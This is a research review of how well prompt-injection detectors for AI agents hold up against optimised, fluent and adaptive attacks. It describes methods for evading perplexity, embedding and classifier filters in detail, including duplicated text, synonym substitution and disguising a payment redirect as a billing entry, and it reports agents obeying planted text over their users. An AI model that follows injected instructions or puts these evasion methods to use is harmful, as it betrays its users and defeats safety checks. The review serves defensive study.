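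Because the attacker can't see the conversation, one text has to work on many users. Each attack method therefore develops its text on a set of invented conversations, and Shi and colleagues measure success on others that the method has not used. They compared three methods:

- Beam Search starts with a plain request for the data, appends random tokens and keeps those that make the theft more probable.
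- Actor Critic has one language model propose texts and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that the theft succeeds.
- TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) also has a language model write and revise the texts, but it needs only Gemini's final output. It favors texts that bring Gemini's response closer to the desired function call.

The first tests used Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, and attack texts developed without regard to the filter. At a 1% false positive rate, the filter flagged 75% of the Beam Search texts on the smaller version of the model and 68.75% on the larger one, but none of the texts from Actor Critic or TAP. The samples were probably small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. Of the window lengths tested, 20 tokens worked best, with a detection rate of 90.5% at a 1% false positive rate.

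Actor Critic and TAP generate natural language, but neither is designed to make it resemble the surrounding email. A blunt command in correct English can look obviously out of place to a person and still have low perplexity. A perplexity filter can therefore miss many crude injections as well as ordinary-looking ones.

Shi and colleagues detected none of the TAP attacks, while the windowed filter tested by Mura and colleagues stopped most jailbreaks written by an earlier version of the same method. The benign samples may explain part of the difference. Mura and colleagues set their threshold on typical chat requests, while Shi and colleagues measured false alarms on spam emails that contained no injections. Spam is often irregular, which may have pushed the threshold up. The attacks also had different aims, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference.

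Shi and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 2.0, this time with a calendar invitation and a passport number. The table gives the attack success rate of the best text each method found.

| Attack method | No defense | Perplexity filter, text developed without it | Perplexity filter, text developed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
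| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

Filtering caught around 70% of Beam Search texts in the earlier tests, but in the first row it lowered their success by no more than one percentage point. The two tests used different models, and they also measured different things. The detection rate covers all the texts that a method produced, whereas the success rate covers only the text that did best with the filter in place. If a filter misses a quarter of all texts, independently of one another, an attacker who generates ten has a 94% chance that at least one gets through, and can send that one to every target.

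The last column shows results for texts developed against Gemini with the filter on. Beam Search and TAP did worse than before. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended system was just as vulnerable but gave the search a noisy signal. An attacker can still use a text developed without the filter, so the higher of the two filtered figures in each row is the better guide to the risk.

### Public jailbreaks and repeated text

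An attacker can write fluent prompts without an optimizer. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts, most from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. Many set up a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. The researchers ran the prompts on six open models behind a perplexity filter with a 10-token window, at five thresholds. No prompt's perplexity score exceeded the threshold in any of the resulting 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered out some prompts.

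The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would be, because they come from the same 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of model and threshold. There were about 69 successful jailbreaks per threshold. The filter's failure to flag them is more telling because nobody had adapted the prompts to evade it. Pratap and colleagues add that the filter's original designers had warned that it fails on jailbreaks written by people.

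In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied injections in documents that an agent finds by searching a large collection, such as a mailbox. The attacker's document contains an instruction and a short string of words that makes the search rank it highly. The researchers used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 100 such documents and 100 clean ones from a collection of finance texts. The clean documents averaged 46.6 and the planted ones 154.1, a difference that looks large enough for a filter to use. When the researchers duplicated the planted text within each document, the average for the planted documents fell to 14.4.

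Perplexity drops because a language model that has processed a passage can predict a second copy almost perfectly. The copy doubles the number of tokens but adds almost nothing to the sum in the formula, so the average inside the exponential halves. Perplexity therefore falls to roughly the square root of its original value, from 154.1 to about 12.4.

This trick defeats only filters that average over the whole text. The probabilities in the first copy stay the same, so a sliding window would still find any improbable stretch. A simple check for duplicated passages would also catch the trick, though it might flag email threads that quote earlier messages. Chang and colleagues measured only the perplexity of whole documents. Their attacker would need text that is fluent throughout to get past a sliding window. AutoDAN had already shown that an optimizer can produce such text, at least for jailbreaks.

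### Distance from normal text in meaning

Comparing meanings might seem a better approach, because an injected request can differ in meaning from the text around it even when its wording is ordinary. Pratap and colleagues list screening based on embeddings as a promising direction for catching fluent attacks. One form is a one-class model, which learns a boundary around normal examples alone. In the simplest case, its builder averages the embeddings of normal texts to get a center μ and flags a text x if

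‖f(x) − μ‖ > R

where f(x) is the embedding of x and the radius R serves as the threshold.

Such a detector suffers from dilution, much as whole-text perplexity does. Suppose that an embedding roughly averages over the whole text and that an injected sentence makes up a tenth of an invitation. If the sentence is on a related subject, with a cosine of 0.6 to the rest, adding it causes an embedding drift of only 0.003. An unrelated sentence, with a cosine of 0, would cause a drift of 0.006. Two harmless invitations about different projects might easily be 0.3 apart. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a detector would struggle to spot the injection without a clean copy of the same invitation for comparison. Scoring each sentence separately, as the detector by Liu and colleagues does, avoids the dilution.

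An attacker can also optimize embeddings directly. Chang and colleagues' attack uses a string of words to move the planted document's embedding toward that of a question the user is likely to ask. Ten tokens were usually enough. The attacker only needs to be able to submit texts to the embedding model, and the attack costs as little as $0.21 per question. In tests with eight embedding models and 11 document collections, the search nearly always ranked the planted document among the top five results.

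Detectors that flag documents for being too far from the user's request are poorly suited to catching this attack, because the planted document is closer to the request than almost every clean document in the collection. A threshold strict enough to flag it would also flag nearly all the clean ones. However, a string optimized for one embedding model may not work on another with a different architecture, so a detector with its own secret embedding model would be harder to fool.

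LatentBreak provides similar evidence about one-class models. The attack replaces words in a prompt with synonyms, keeping each one only if it moves the prompt's representation inside the target model closer to the average representation of 128 harmless requests and a second model classifies the meaning as unchanged. The distance to that average has the same form as the one-class score above, but uses the target model's internal activations instead of an ordinary embedding. On the open model Mistral-7B, the substitutions raised the share of forbidden requests that succeeded from 17% to 76%.

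Both results are indirect, because neither group ran an embedding detector against its attack. Chang and colleagues attacked a search ranking, and Mura and colleagues attacked a model's refusals. LatentBreak also requires access to the target model's internals, which an outsider sending an invitation to a commercial assistant would not have. Still, the two attacks make it doubtful that distance in meaning would remain an effective signal against an attacker who optimizes against it. Neither group tested how well it catches static injections.

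### What the filters stop

Perplexity filters catch text that random search has filled with meaningless tokens, and a windowed filter catches it even inside a long document. These filters also need little computation. Shi and colleagues note that a language model already computes the necessary probabilities while processing a text, so a well-built filter may add no computation.

The filters may also discourage some simple tricks. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues took a crude injection and repeatedly changed the case of random letters and dropped random vowels, keeping the version that worked best. Within 100 steps, the injection's success rate on held-out conversations with Gemini 2.0 rose from 4% to 32%. Such misspelled text should have high perplexity, although Shi and colleagues did not run the filter on it.

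Training the agent's model to resist injections can stop many of the same gibberish attacks. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks. Without any external filter, Beam Search's success rate fell from 75% on Gemini 2.0 to 4% on Gemini 2.5 in the email test, and from 99% to zero in the calendar test. TAP's fluent texts still succeeded 95% of the time in the calendar test. A perplexity filter would have added little protection for Gemini 2.5 in these tests, because the attacks it is good at catching already failed almost every time.

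## Tests of trained classifiers on fixed sets of attacks

A trained classifier can flag fluent text that a perplexity filter misses, because it does not require improbable wording. Whether it flags an ordinary-looking injection depends on which features it learned from its training examples.

### How developers build them

Many of these detectors start from DeBERTa, a small language model that analyzes text instead of writing it. The developer gives the model two outputs, z₀ for benign text and z₁ for injections, and converts them to a score:

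p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is the sum of −log p for each known injection and −log(1 − p) for each benign text, where p is the model's score for that text. An injection that scores 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, while one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes the scores of known attacks toward 1. Attacks missing from the training sample have no effect on the loss.

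The security company ProtectAI built its detector on DeBERTa, and so did Meta with Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the training data include synthetic injections and attacks that testers had used on earlier versions. Meta also modified the tokenizer so that inserted spaces and broken-up words are less likely to disguise an attack, and added a term to the loss based on a quantity called energy:

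E = −log(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Energy is strongly negative when either output is large. Meta penalizes strongly negative energy on benign training texts to keep the model from overfitting to them.

The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections, which Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* defined as content with "out of place" commands or instructions directed at a language model. Meta's example was a casual request to recommend one product over all others. Prompt Guard 2 labels inputs only as benign or malicious, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes as a simplification. The old definition better fits the request hidden in the calendar invitation, which is out of place but not visibly malicious.

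Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scoring them in parallel, so the classifier scores each segment without the context of the others.

A third detector, PIGuard, was designed to correct a flaw in earlier classifiers. *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced PIGuard, showed that those classifiers had learned to label text malicious just because it contained words such as "ignore".

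### Shortcuts in the training data

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, explain formally how such shortcuts arise. Let y be the label of a training text x, and let φ(x) be a surface feature, such as a particular word or the position of a sentence. A shortcut is likely when

I(φ(x); y) ≫ I(intent(x); y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If nearly every injection in the training set comes at the end of a text, a model can achieve a low loss by distrusting endings.

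Most of their experiments test models trained to resist injections, not separate detectors. In one test, they put two harmless exam questions in the same prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained with a defense called StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The original model refused the second question 4% of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested five classifiers on harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks, then removed those words. ProtectAI's detector flagged 54% of the prompts before the removal and 24% after, while a detector from the company deepset flagged 88% before and 87% after. Single words evidently influence some classifiers far more than others. Because all the prompts were harmless, the experiment does not show how many injections a classifier misses when the usual words are absent.

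### Familiar attacks in altered form

*PIDS-Bench*, published in September 2026, sorts its attacks into six strategies:

- direct commands to disregard earlier instructions (29% of the attacks)
- false context that redirects the model (24%)
- role-play (15%)
- attempts to extract protected content (13%)
- instructions inside tool calls or tool responses (10%)
- encoded instructions (9%)

The benchmark compares seven detectors. Three were trained on its 27,093 training texts: versions of the language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a simple model that assigns weights to words and word pairs. The other four were ready-made detectors with no training on the benchmark.

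The table uses the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are injections). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | F1 on held-out texts | Detection rate on disguised attacks | F1 in specialized fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the benchmark | 0.988 | 99% | 0.960 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the benchmark | 0.983 | 99% | 0.889 |
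| Word and word-pair model | 0.966 | 97% | 0.951 |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 91% | 0.910 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97% | 0.795 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 48% | 0.792 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 32% | 0.190 |

The two language models trained on the benchmark detected at least 95% of the attacks in each of the six strategies. But the word-based model did nearly as well on the held-out texts, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of these attacks. Apart from very common words, the terms it weighted most heavily included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". An attacker could ask an agent to copy the week's meetings into a new event without using any of these terms.

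The high scores also come partly from how the benchmark's builders wrote the attacks. GPT-4o-mini produced 39% of the injections in the held-out test by paraphrasing real ones. The builders made sure that paraphrases of the same attack never appeared in both the training and test sets, but the paraphrases share a style. The word-based model had an F1 of 0.996 on the texts generated this way and 0.947 on the rest.

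The disguised attacks contain look-alike letters, digits in place of letters, or invisible characters. The training data include the same kinds of disguise, so a high detection rate shows only that the detectors can detect disguises they were trained on.

GPT-4o-mini wrote new attacks in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming. DistilBERT detected at least 99% of them in the first three fields but only 44% in programming, with large differences between training runs. The word-based model detected 92% of the programming attacks, although it had scored lower than DistilBERT on familiar text. Another set contains prompts that are put into a data format, padded with other text or given an official-looking prefix. These changes mainly increased false alarms.

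Prompt Guard 2 detected only 37% of the held-out injections. *PIDS-Bench* classes it as a general safety classifier, but Meta describes it as a detector of injections and jailbreaks, so a broader purpose probably doesn't explain the low detection rate. The default threshold of 0.5 may have contributed.

The benchmark consists of single English prompts, many from collections of attacks on chatbots, and explicitly excludes attackers who adapt to the detector's output. Its held-out scores are therefore little evidence of whether the detector would catch a request written to blend into an email or a calendar record.

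### Benign wording inside documents

*Confidently Wrong*, from June 2026, comes closer to that case. It tested ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with each threshold set to flag 1% of a collection of harmless standalone prompts. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one.

At these thresholds, the three detectors caught 86%, 99% and 92% of jailbreaks, in the same order. The test then used emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. In 150 of them, the instruction was worded as a benign request, such as to translate the answer or write it in emoji. The detection rates fell to 31%, 31% and 3%. ProtectAI's detector also flagged 40% of the clean documents, so it flagged clean documents at a higher rate than those with an injection.

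A different threshold would not have helped much. With each detector's threshold set to flag only 1% of the clean documents, the detectors missed 99%, 96% and 100% of the attacks.

To find out why, the study separately varied whether the instructions had harmful or benign wording and whether they appeared alone or inside a document. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Benign wording, alone | Benign wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
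|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector built for agents should score an instruction higher when an attacker puts it in a document, because the instruction then becomes an indirect injection. None of the detectors showed a meaningful increase. With ProtectAI's detector, the average score for benign-worded instructions fell to about a seventh of its original value.

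The scores might have dropped only because documents are longer than single instructions. A further test surrounded the same benign-worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding, so length cannot explain the drop. Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero in both cases.

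ProtectAI's detector reacts to some benign-worded instructions on their own, but its score drops when a normal document surrounds them. Prompt Guard 2 hardly reacts to such instructions, alone or in a document. Splitting a document into sentences might therefore help ProtectAI's detector, but not Prompt Guard 2.

*Confidently Wrong* concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. The average scores support this for the larger Prompt Guard 2, but less well for the other two detectors. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 gave harmful and benign wording nearly the same score when the instructions stood alone, and ProtectAI's detector gave benign wording the higher score. Harmful instructions inside documents also averaged below 0.1 on all three detectors.

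All three average scores for benign wording in a document are far below the usual threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two of them, 0.070 and 0.005, are above the study's own thresholds for those detectors. A few high scores can raise an average, so the detection rates of 31%, 31% and 3% better measure how many attacks got through.

These attacks also did not look ordinary in every respect. For example, a request for emoji at the end of a business email has harmless wording but doesn't fit the email's topic. The inputs were short, with a median of 19 tokens. A request that fits the topic of a longer document should be at least as hard to detect, but the study did not test one.

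The same study measured whether the missed attacks worked. It gave 210 injections, including some with harmful wording, to two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, with no other defense. The larger version followed 41% of them and the smaller one 43%. For ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2, missed attacks succeeded about as often as detected ones. ProtectAI's detector missed 68% of the injections, and 26% of all injections both passed it and succeeded against the larger model, close to the 28% expected if evasion and success were independent (68% × 41%).

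Missed attacks had average scores between 0.001 and 0.007, so a system that sends only borderline inputs to a slower second check would let most of them through without that check.

A language model used as a judge may do better than these classifiers. The study used the larger Qwen2.5 model, scoring each input by the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether it contained an injection. On the benign-worded instructions in documents, the judge's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the three classifiers. It still missed 81% of them because the threshold, chosen on standalone prompts, was too high for documents. This is easier to fix than the classifiers' poor ranking, since the judge scored most injections above clean documents.

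### Explicit and subtle instructions

Matching known phrases is a useful baseline because it shows how much of a fixed attack set a detector can catch without any training. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the phrase patterns of prompt-shield, an open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks, with the tool's trained classifier switched off. None of the attacks were used to design the patterns.

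The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, and about 99% of attempts to steal data. Munirathinam reports that detection leveled off at 35% to 45% for subtle instructions, which look like legitimate tasks and contain no such commands. Detection rates for individual groups of subtle attacks varied more widely, from 12% to 75%, with an average of about 37%.

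The high detection rate for data theft depends on conspicuous details such as web addresses and account numbers. The calendar attack on Gemini put its summary in an event the attacker could already open, so it did not need to send anything to an outside address.

Munirathinam also tested a detector that looks for abrupt changes of writing style within a document. Adding it to the phrase patterns raised F1 from 0.889 to 1.000 on a set of artificial documents whose injections were in capital letters. Munirathinam then generated 50 business documents, 30 of which contained injections in the same conversational style as the text around them, and the style detector alone caught none of these injections.

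The style detector, the phrase patterns and a third method together caught 22 of the 30. The F1 of 0.815 implies two false alarms on the 20 clean documents. The combination found every attempt to steal data, misuse a tool or change the model's role, but only a sixth of the attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions. An attacker can therefore evade a detector of style changes by matching the style, but what the attack requests may still reveal it.

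### What access to context adds

Some recent classifiers have much better results. Munirathinam cites PromptSentinel-X, a 2026 detector with 98.5% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate on 465 test texts. But those texts follow the same distribution as its training data, so the result is comparable to the high held-out scores in *PIDS-Bench*.

The evidence for the context-aware detector by Liu and colleagues is stronger, because they tested it inside a working agent and on tasks unlike its training data. The detector deletes sentences that look malicious in context. They trained it on artificial documents with injections inserted at random positions, so that it could not rely on where an attack appeared, which is one of the shortcuts that Li and colleagues describe.

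The next table compares it with three classifiers that receive no user request. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and every attack used the same ready-made template.

| Detector | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility without attacks | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 56.1% | 62.6% | 48.4% | 36.7% |
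| ProtectAI | 7.9% | 47.4% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 44.5% | 4.2% | 20.0% |
| Context-aware | 0.0% | 57.6% | 3.5% | 36.7% |

PIGuard stopped these attacks almost as well as the context-aware detector, without the extra information. The context-aware detector's advantage was in utility, which was 13 percentage points higher than with PIGuard on AgentDojo and nearly 17 points higher on AgentDyn. With ProtectAI's detector, the attack success rate on AgentDyn was low, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks.

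Context is only one possible reason for the context-aware detector's higher utility. The detector can remove one sentence and keep the others, whereas PIGuard gives a single verdict on a whole text. The detector's training documents were also modeled on the three AgentDojo environments used in the test, which gives it an advantage on AgentDojo and a smaller one on AgentDyn, where the tools and tasks were new.

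Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of context more cleanly on AgentDyn, where utility dropped when they removed the user's request or the surrounding text. But utility on that benchmark also changed erratically with the threshold, from 18.3% at 0.25 to 36.7% at 0.5 and 23.3% at 0.75. A higher threshold deletes fewer sentences, so it should not reduce utility on clean inputs. The 13-point drop between 0.5 and 0.75 suggests a lot of random variation, which could also explain the 8-point drop from removing the user's request.

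The evidence that context helps against ordinary-looking injections is weaker still, because the attack template was obvious. A direct test would keep the document fixed and change only the user's request, so that the same sentence is legitimate in one case and malicious in the other. Liu and colleagues also point out that if an attacker works an instruction into a sentence the task needs, a detector that scores by sentence must either keep the instruction or delete the needed text with it.

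### From a test set to an attacker

Testing a detector on a fixed set of attacks can show how well it catches those attacks and others drawn from the same source. If it catches all of 300 independent samples, its true miss rate for that source is below 1% with 95% confidence. Repeating one template in 300 different tasks gives much less information, because the detector may recognize the template every time.

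Fixed sets are also useful for measuring how sensitive a detector is to wording. An experimenter can keep an instruction constant and change only the text around it, as *Confidently Wrong* did with coherent text and padding. The difference in scores shows what the detector responds to. Such comparisons are harder when the attack changes at every attempt.

The overall detection rate does not apply to an attacker who can choose what to send, because they can reuse any text that gets through. How easily they can find such text depends on how much of it exists outside the test set and on what they can learn from the system's responses. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from zero with the fixed template to 27% when an automated attacker could revise the text after each attempt.

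## Adaptive attacks on trained classifiers

An automated attacker usually works in a loop. Nasr and colleagues describe four steps that most adaptive attacks share:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate injections.
2. Score: place each candidate where the agent will read it, run the defended agent and record the result.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use the results to guide the next proposals, for instance by showing them to the language model that writes the candidates.

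How quickly an attacker can improve an attack depends on what they learn from each attempt. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores three versions of a request at 0.97, 0.80 and 0.62. It flags all three, so an attacker who learns only that the attack failed gets the same result each time. An attacker who also sees the scores can tell that the third version came closest and continue from there.

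Attackers have the most access when they can see the internals of both the agent's model and the detector, which lets an optimizer calculate which tokens to change. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used this access to add optimized strings to 100 injections. ProtectAI's detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones aimed at an agent running Vicuna-7B and 10% of those aimed at Llama 3. Both are small, older open models, and strings of this type are often gibberish. The result shows that an attacker with full access can lower a classifier's score almost at will, but not that ordinary wording would have the same effect.

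### A search that receives the detector's score

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 defenses, including four detectors: ProtectAI's, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, a commercial product whose workings are not public.

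The attack was run on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel environments, with up to 800 queries to the defended agent for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote candidate injections after reading a selection of earlier attempts, along with the detector's score and verdict and the agent's output. A second language model graded every attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would not have shown whether the search was making progress. The search also kept the best texts of different lengths and kinds to avoid converging too early on one approach.

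The static attack in the table is a ready-made AgentDojo template. The median number of queries covers only the cases where the search eventually found a successful attack.

| Agent's model | Detector | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
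| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | ProtectAI | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Guard | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 76 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, every detector made the attacker work harder, but only PIGuard left a large share of cases unbroken. If every attempt in every case had the same 1.5% chance of success, the median would be 46 queries, as it was with PIGuard, but only about six cases in a million would survive 800 attempts. With PIGuard, 29% did. Some combinations of task and goal are therefore probably much harder to attack than others, which fits Nasr and colleagues' observation that the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

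The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector, so the static test could not distinguish PIGuard from no defense. The adaptive search could, and it also showed that Prompt Guard did not change the attack success rate on this model.

ProtectAI's 81% and the figure for no detector cover different cases, so comparing them doesn't show that the detector is worse than having none. The detector sometimes mistook the secret that the agent was supposed to leak for an attack and removed it. Nasr and colleagues excluded the goals that this made impossible.

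Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step that had to come before the user's task, such as a company procedure or a request from an event's organizer. They had no obviously harmful content and did not openly tell the agent to disregard the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors cannot flag such texts out of context without many more false alarms. The search also included encodings, other languages and different data formats, but the researchers noticed no entirely new strategy, and familiar tricks worked once the attacker could refine them.

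### People against the same defenses

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web form, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The organizers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defense might be running. Shorter successful injections earned more points, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200.

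The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and a defense. Together, the participants broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario that the search attempted only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so a skilled individual was roughly as good as the search.

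Submissions often succeeded at a higher rate with a detector than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded with no detector and 23.8% with the larger Prompt Guard 2. Against the version of that model that reasons before answering, 12.8% succeeded with no detector and 32.5% with ProtectAI's detector. Across the 12 comparisons involving these two detectors, the success rate was higher with the detector in nine, equal in two and lower in one.

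A detector that can only withhold text does not make that text more persuasive, so the submissions must have differed, which could have happened in several ways. Each pair of challenges used the same task and attacker goal, so participants who had broken the undefended version could reuse their text on the defended one. Beginners and people who repeatedly submitted the same text may have been more common on one challenge than on the other. The prize for brevity also encouraged people to resubmit a working text with a few words removed, and each shorter version that worked counted as another success.

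Suppose beginners send 1,000 texts to the undefended agent and 50 succeed. Experienced participants then send 200 of their best texts to the defended agent. The detector blocks 100 of them, but 40 of the rest succeed, so the success rate is 20% with the detector and 5% without it. To measure the detector's effect, the organizers would have to send the same texts to both agents.

Per-submission success rates can also miss successful attacks. The rates were 0.0% for GPT-5 on the travel task, with and without ProtectAI's detector, even though at least one participant broke each shared scenario. A submission earned points only if the agent also completed the user's task, while the comparison with the search counted only the attacker's goal. Either this difference or rounding may explain the discrepancy.

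### An attacker who can only count successes

Someone who plants text in a bill or a hotel review cannot normally read the detector's score. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, therefore gave their attacker much less information. The attacker writes one text x, which agents will read while handling a set C of different user requests, and learns only how many times the attack worked:

S(x) = Σ over c in C of 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c]

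The bracketed term is 1 if the attack works in that case and 0 otherwise. An attacker trying to redirect payments could get this number by counting the payments that arrive.

The search starts from existing attacks. In each of six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the five best texts so far with their success counts, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. Its instructions don't identify which defense is running, but they describe the main types of defense and the styles of text that tend to get past each.

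Ma and colleagues tested the attack on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. The detectors scored each sentence of a tool's output separately, and the system deleted the flagged sentences. Each cell below gives the static attack's success rate, then the adaptive attack's.

| Agent's model | No detector | PIGuard | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 0.0% / 28.0% | 7.2% / 15.4% | 54.2% / 49.4% |
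| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 0.0% / 4.6% | 4.6% / 6.4% | 41.9% / 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 0.0% / 10.5% | 4.6% / 7.2% | 21.3% / 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 0.0% / 5.1% | 3.1% / 2.8% | 3.6% / 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 0.8% | 2.8% / 1.3% | 0.0% / 1.0% |

In some cells the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better.

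With PIGuard, the static attack failed every time on all five models, while the adaptive attack succeeded at least occasionally on each. The adaptive attack's 28.0% success rate on GPT-4o-mini is close to the 27% that Liu and colleagues measured, but the results are not independent because two researchers worked on both studies. The 28.0% is also an average, and the rate varied widely by environment, with 56.3% in banking, 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel.

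The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash was much lower because the model and the detector both contributed to the protection. Without a detector, the static command worked almost as often on Gemini 2.5 Flash as on GPT-4o-mini, but the newly written texts, which were generally less blunt, worked much less often on it (34.7% against 52.4%). PIGuard stopped the blunt command on both models, which left the attacker with the kind of text that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at resisting.

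When Ma and colleagues also gave the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They found that the search had concentrated on passing the detector and produced texts that were worse at directing the agent. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, the result suggests that a detector can hinder even an attacker who has learned to evade it, because the evasive wording may be less effective. Doubling the number of rounds to 12 raised success only slightly, to 30.8%.

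### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user requests by how much they leave to outside content:

- Fully specified: the user states the action and every detail, such as the new address for an account.
- Parameter-open: the user states the action but leaves a detail to a document, as in a request to pay a particular bill.
- Action-open: the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, such as everything on a to-do list.

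The adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose steeply from the first category to the third.

| Detector | Fully specified | Parameter-open | Action-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |

If a user asks an agent to summarize a document, an attacker's instruction in the document has to divert the agent from that task. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the agent is already looking for instructions there, and the attacker only has to add an item. That item can have the same form and tone as the legitimate ones, so a detector that uses only the text would have to flag legitimate items too in order to catch it.

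Attackers can exploit parameter-open requests in a similar way. In one run, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard deleted nearly all of the static injection from the file. The adaptive version contained no explicit command and looked like ordinary billing information that named the attacker as payee. PIGuard let all of it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

The action-open figures come from very few tasks. AgentDojo's three environments contain four such requests, which make up 24 attack cases, so PIGuard's 54.2% represents 13 successes. AgentDyn has 12 action-open requests, and the same pattern appeared in two of its three environments. In the third, which covers everyday errands, the agent read much the same outside content whatever the user had asked, and the undefended agent was easy to hijack in every category.

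### Restricting actions instead of screening text

Some defenses limit what the agent can do after it has read an injection, so they do not need to recognize the text. Ma and colleagues tested four:

- Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules about which tool calls are allowed, and ordinary program code enforces them.
- DRIFT plans the agent's actions in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan.
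- CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model without access to tools reads the outside content. It also checks where the details of each tool call came from.
- ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, came from untrusted content.

The next table compares them with PIGuard, again with the static attack first and the adaptive one second.

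| Defense | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% / 28.0% | 0.0% / 4.6% |
| Progent | 8.2% / 7.7% | 1.5% / 3.6% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% / 6.4% | 3.9% / 9.0% |
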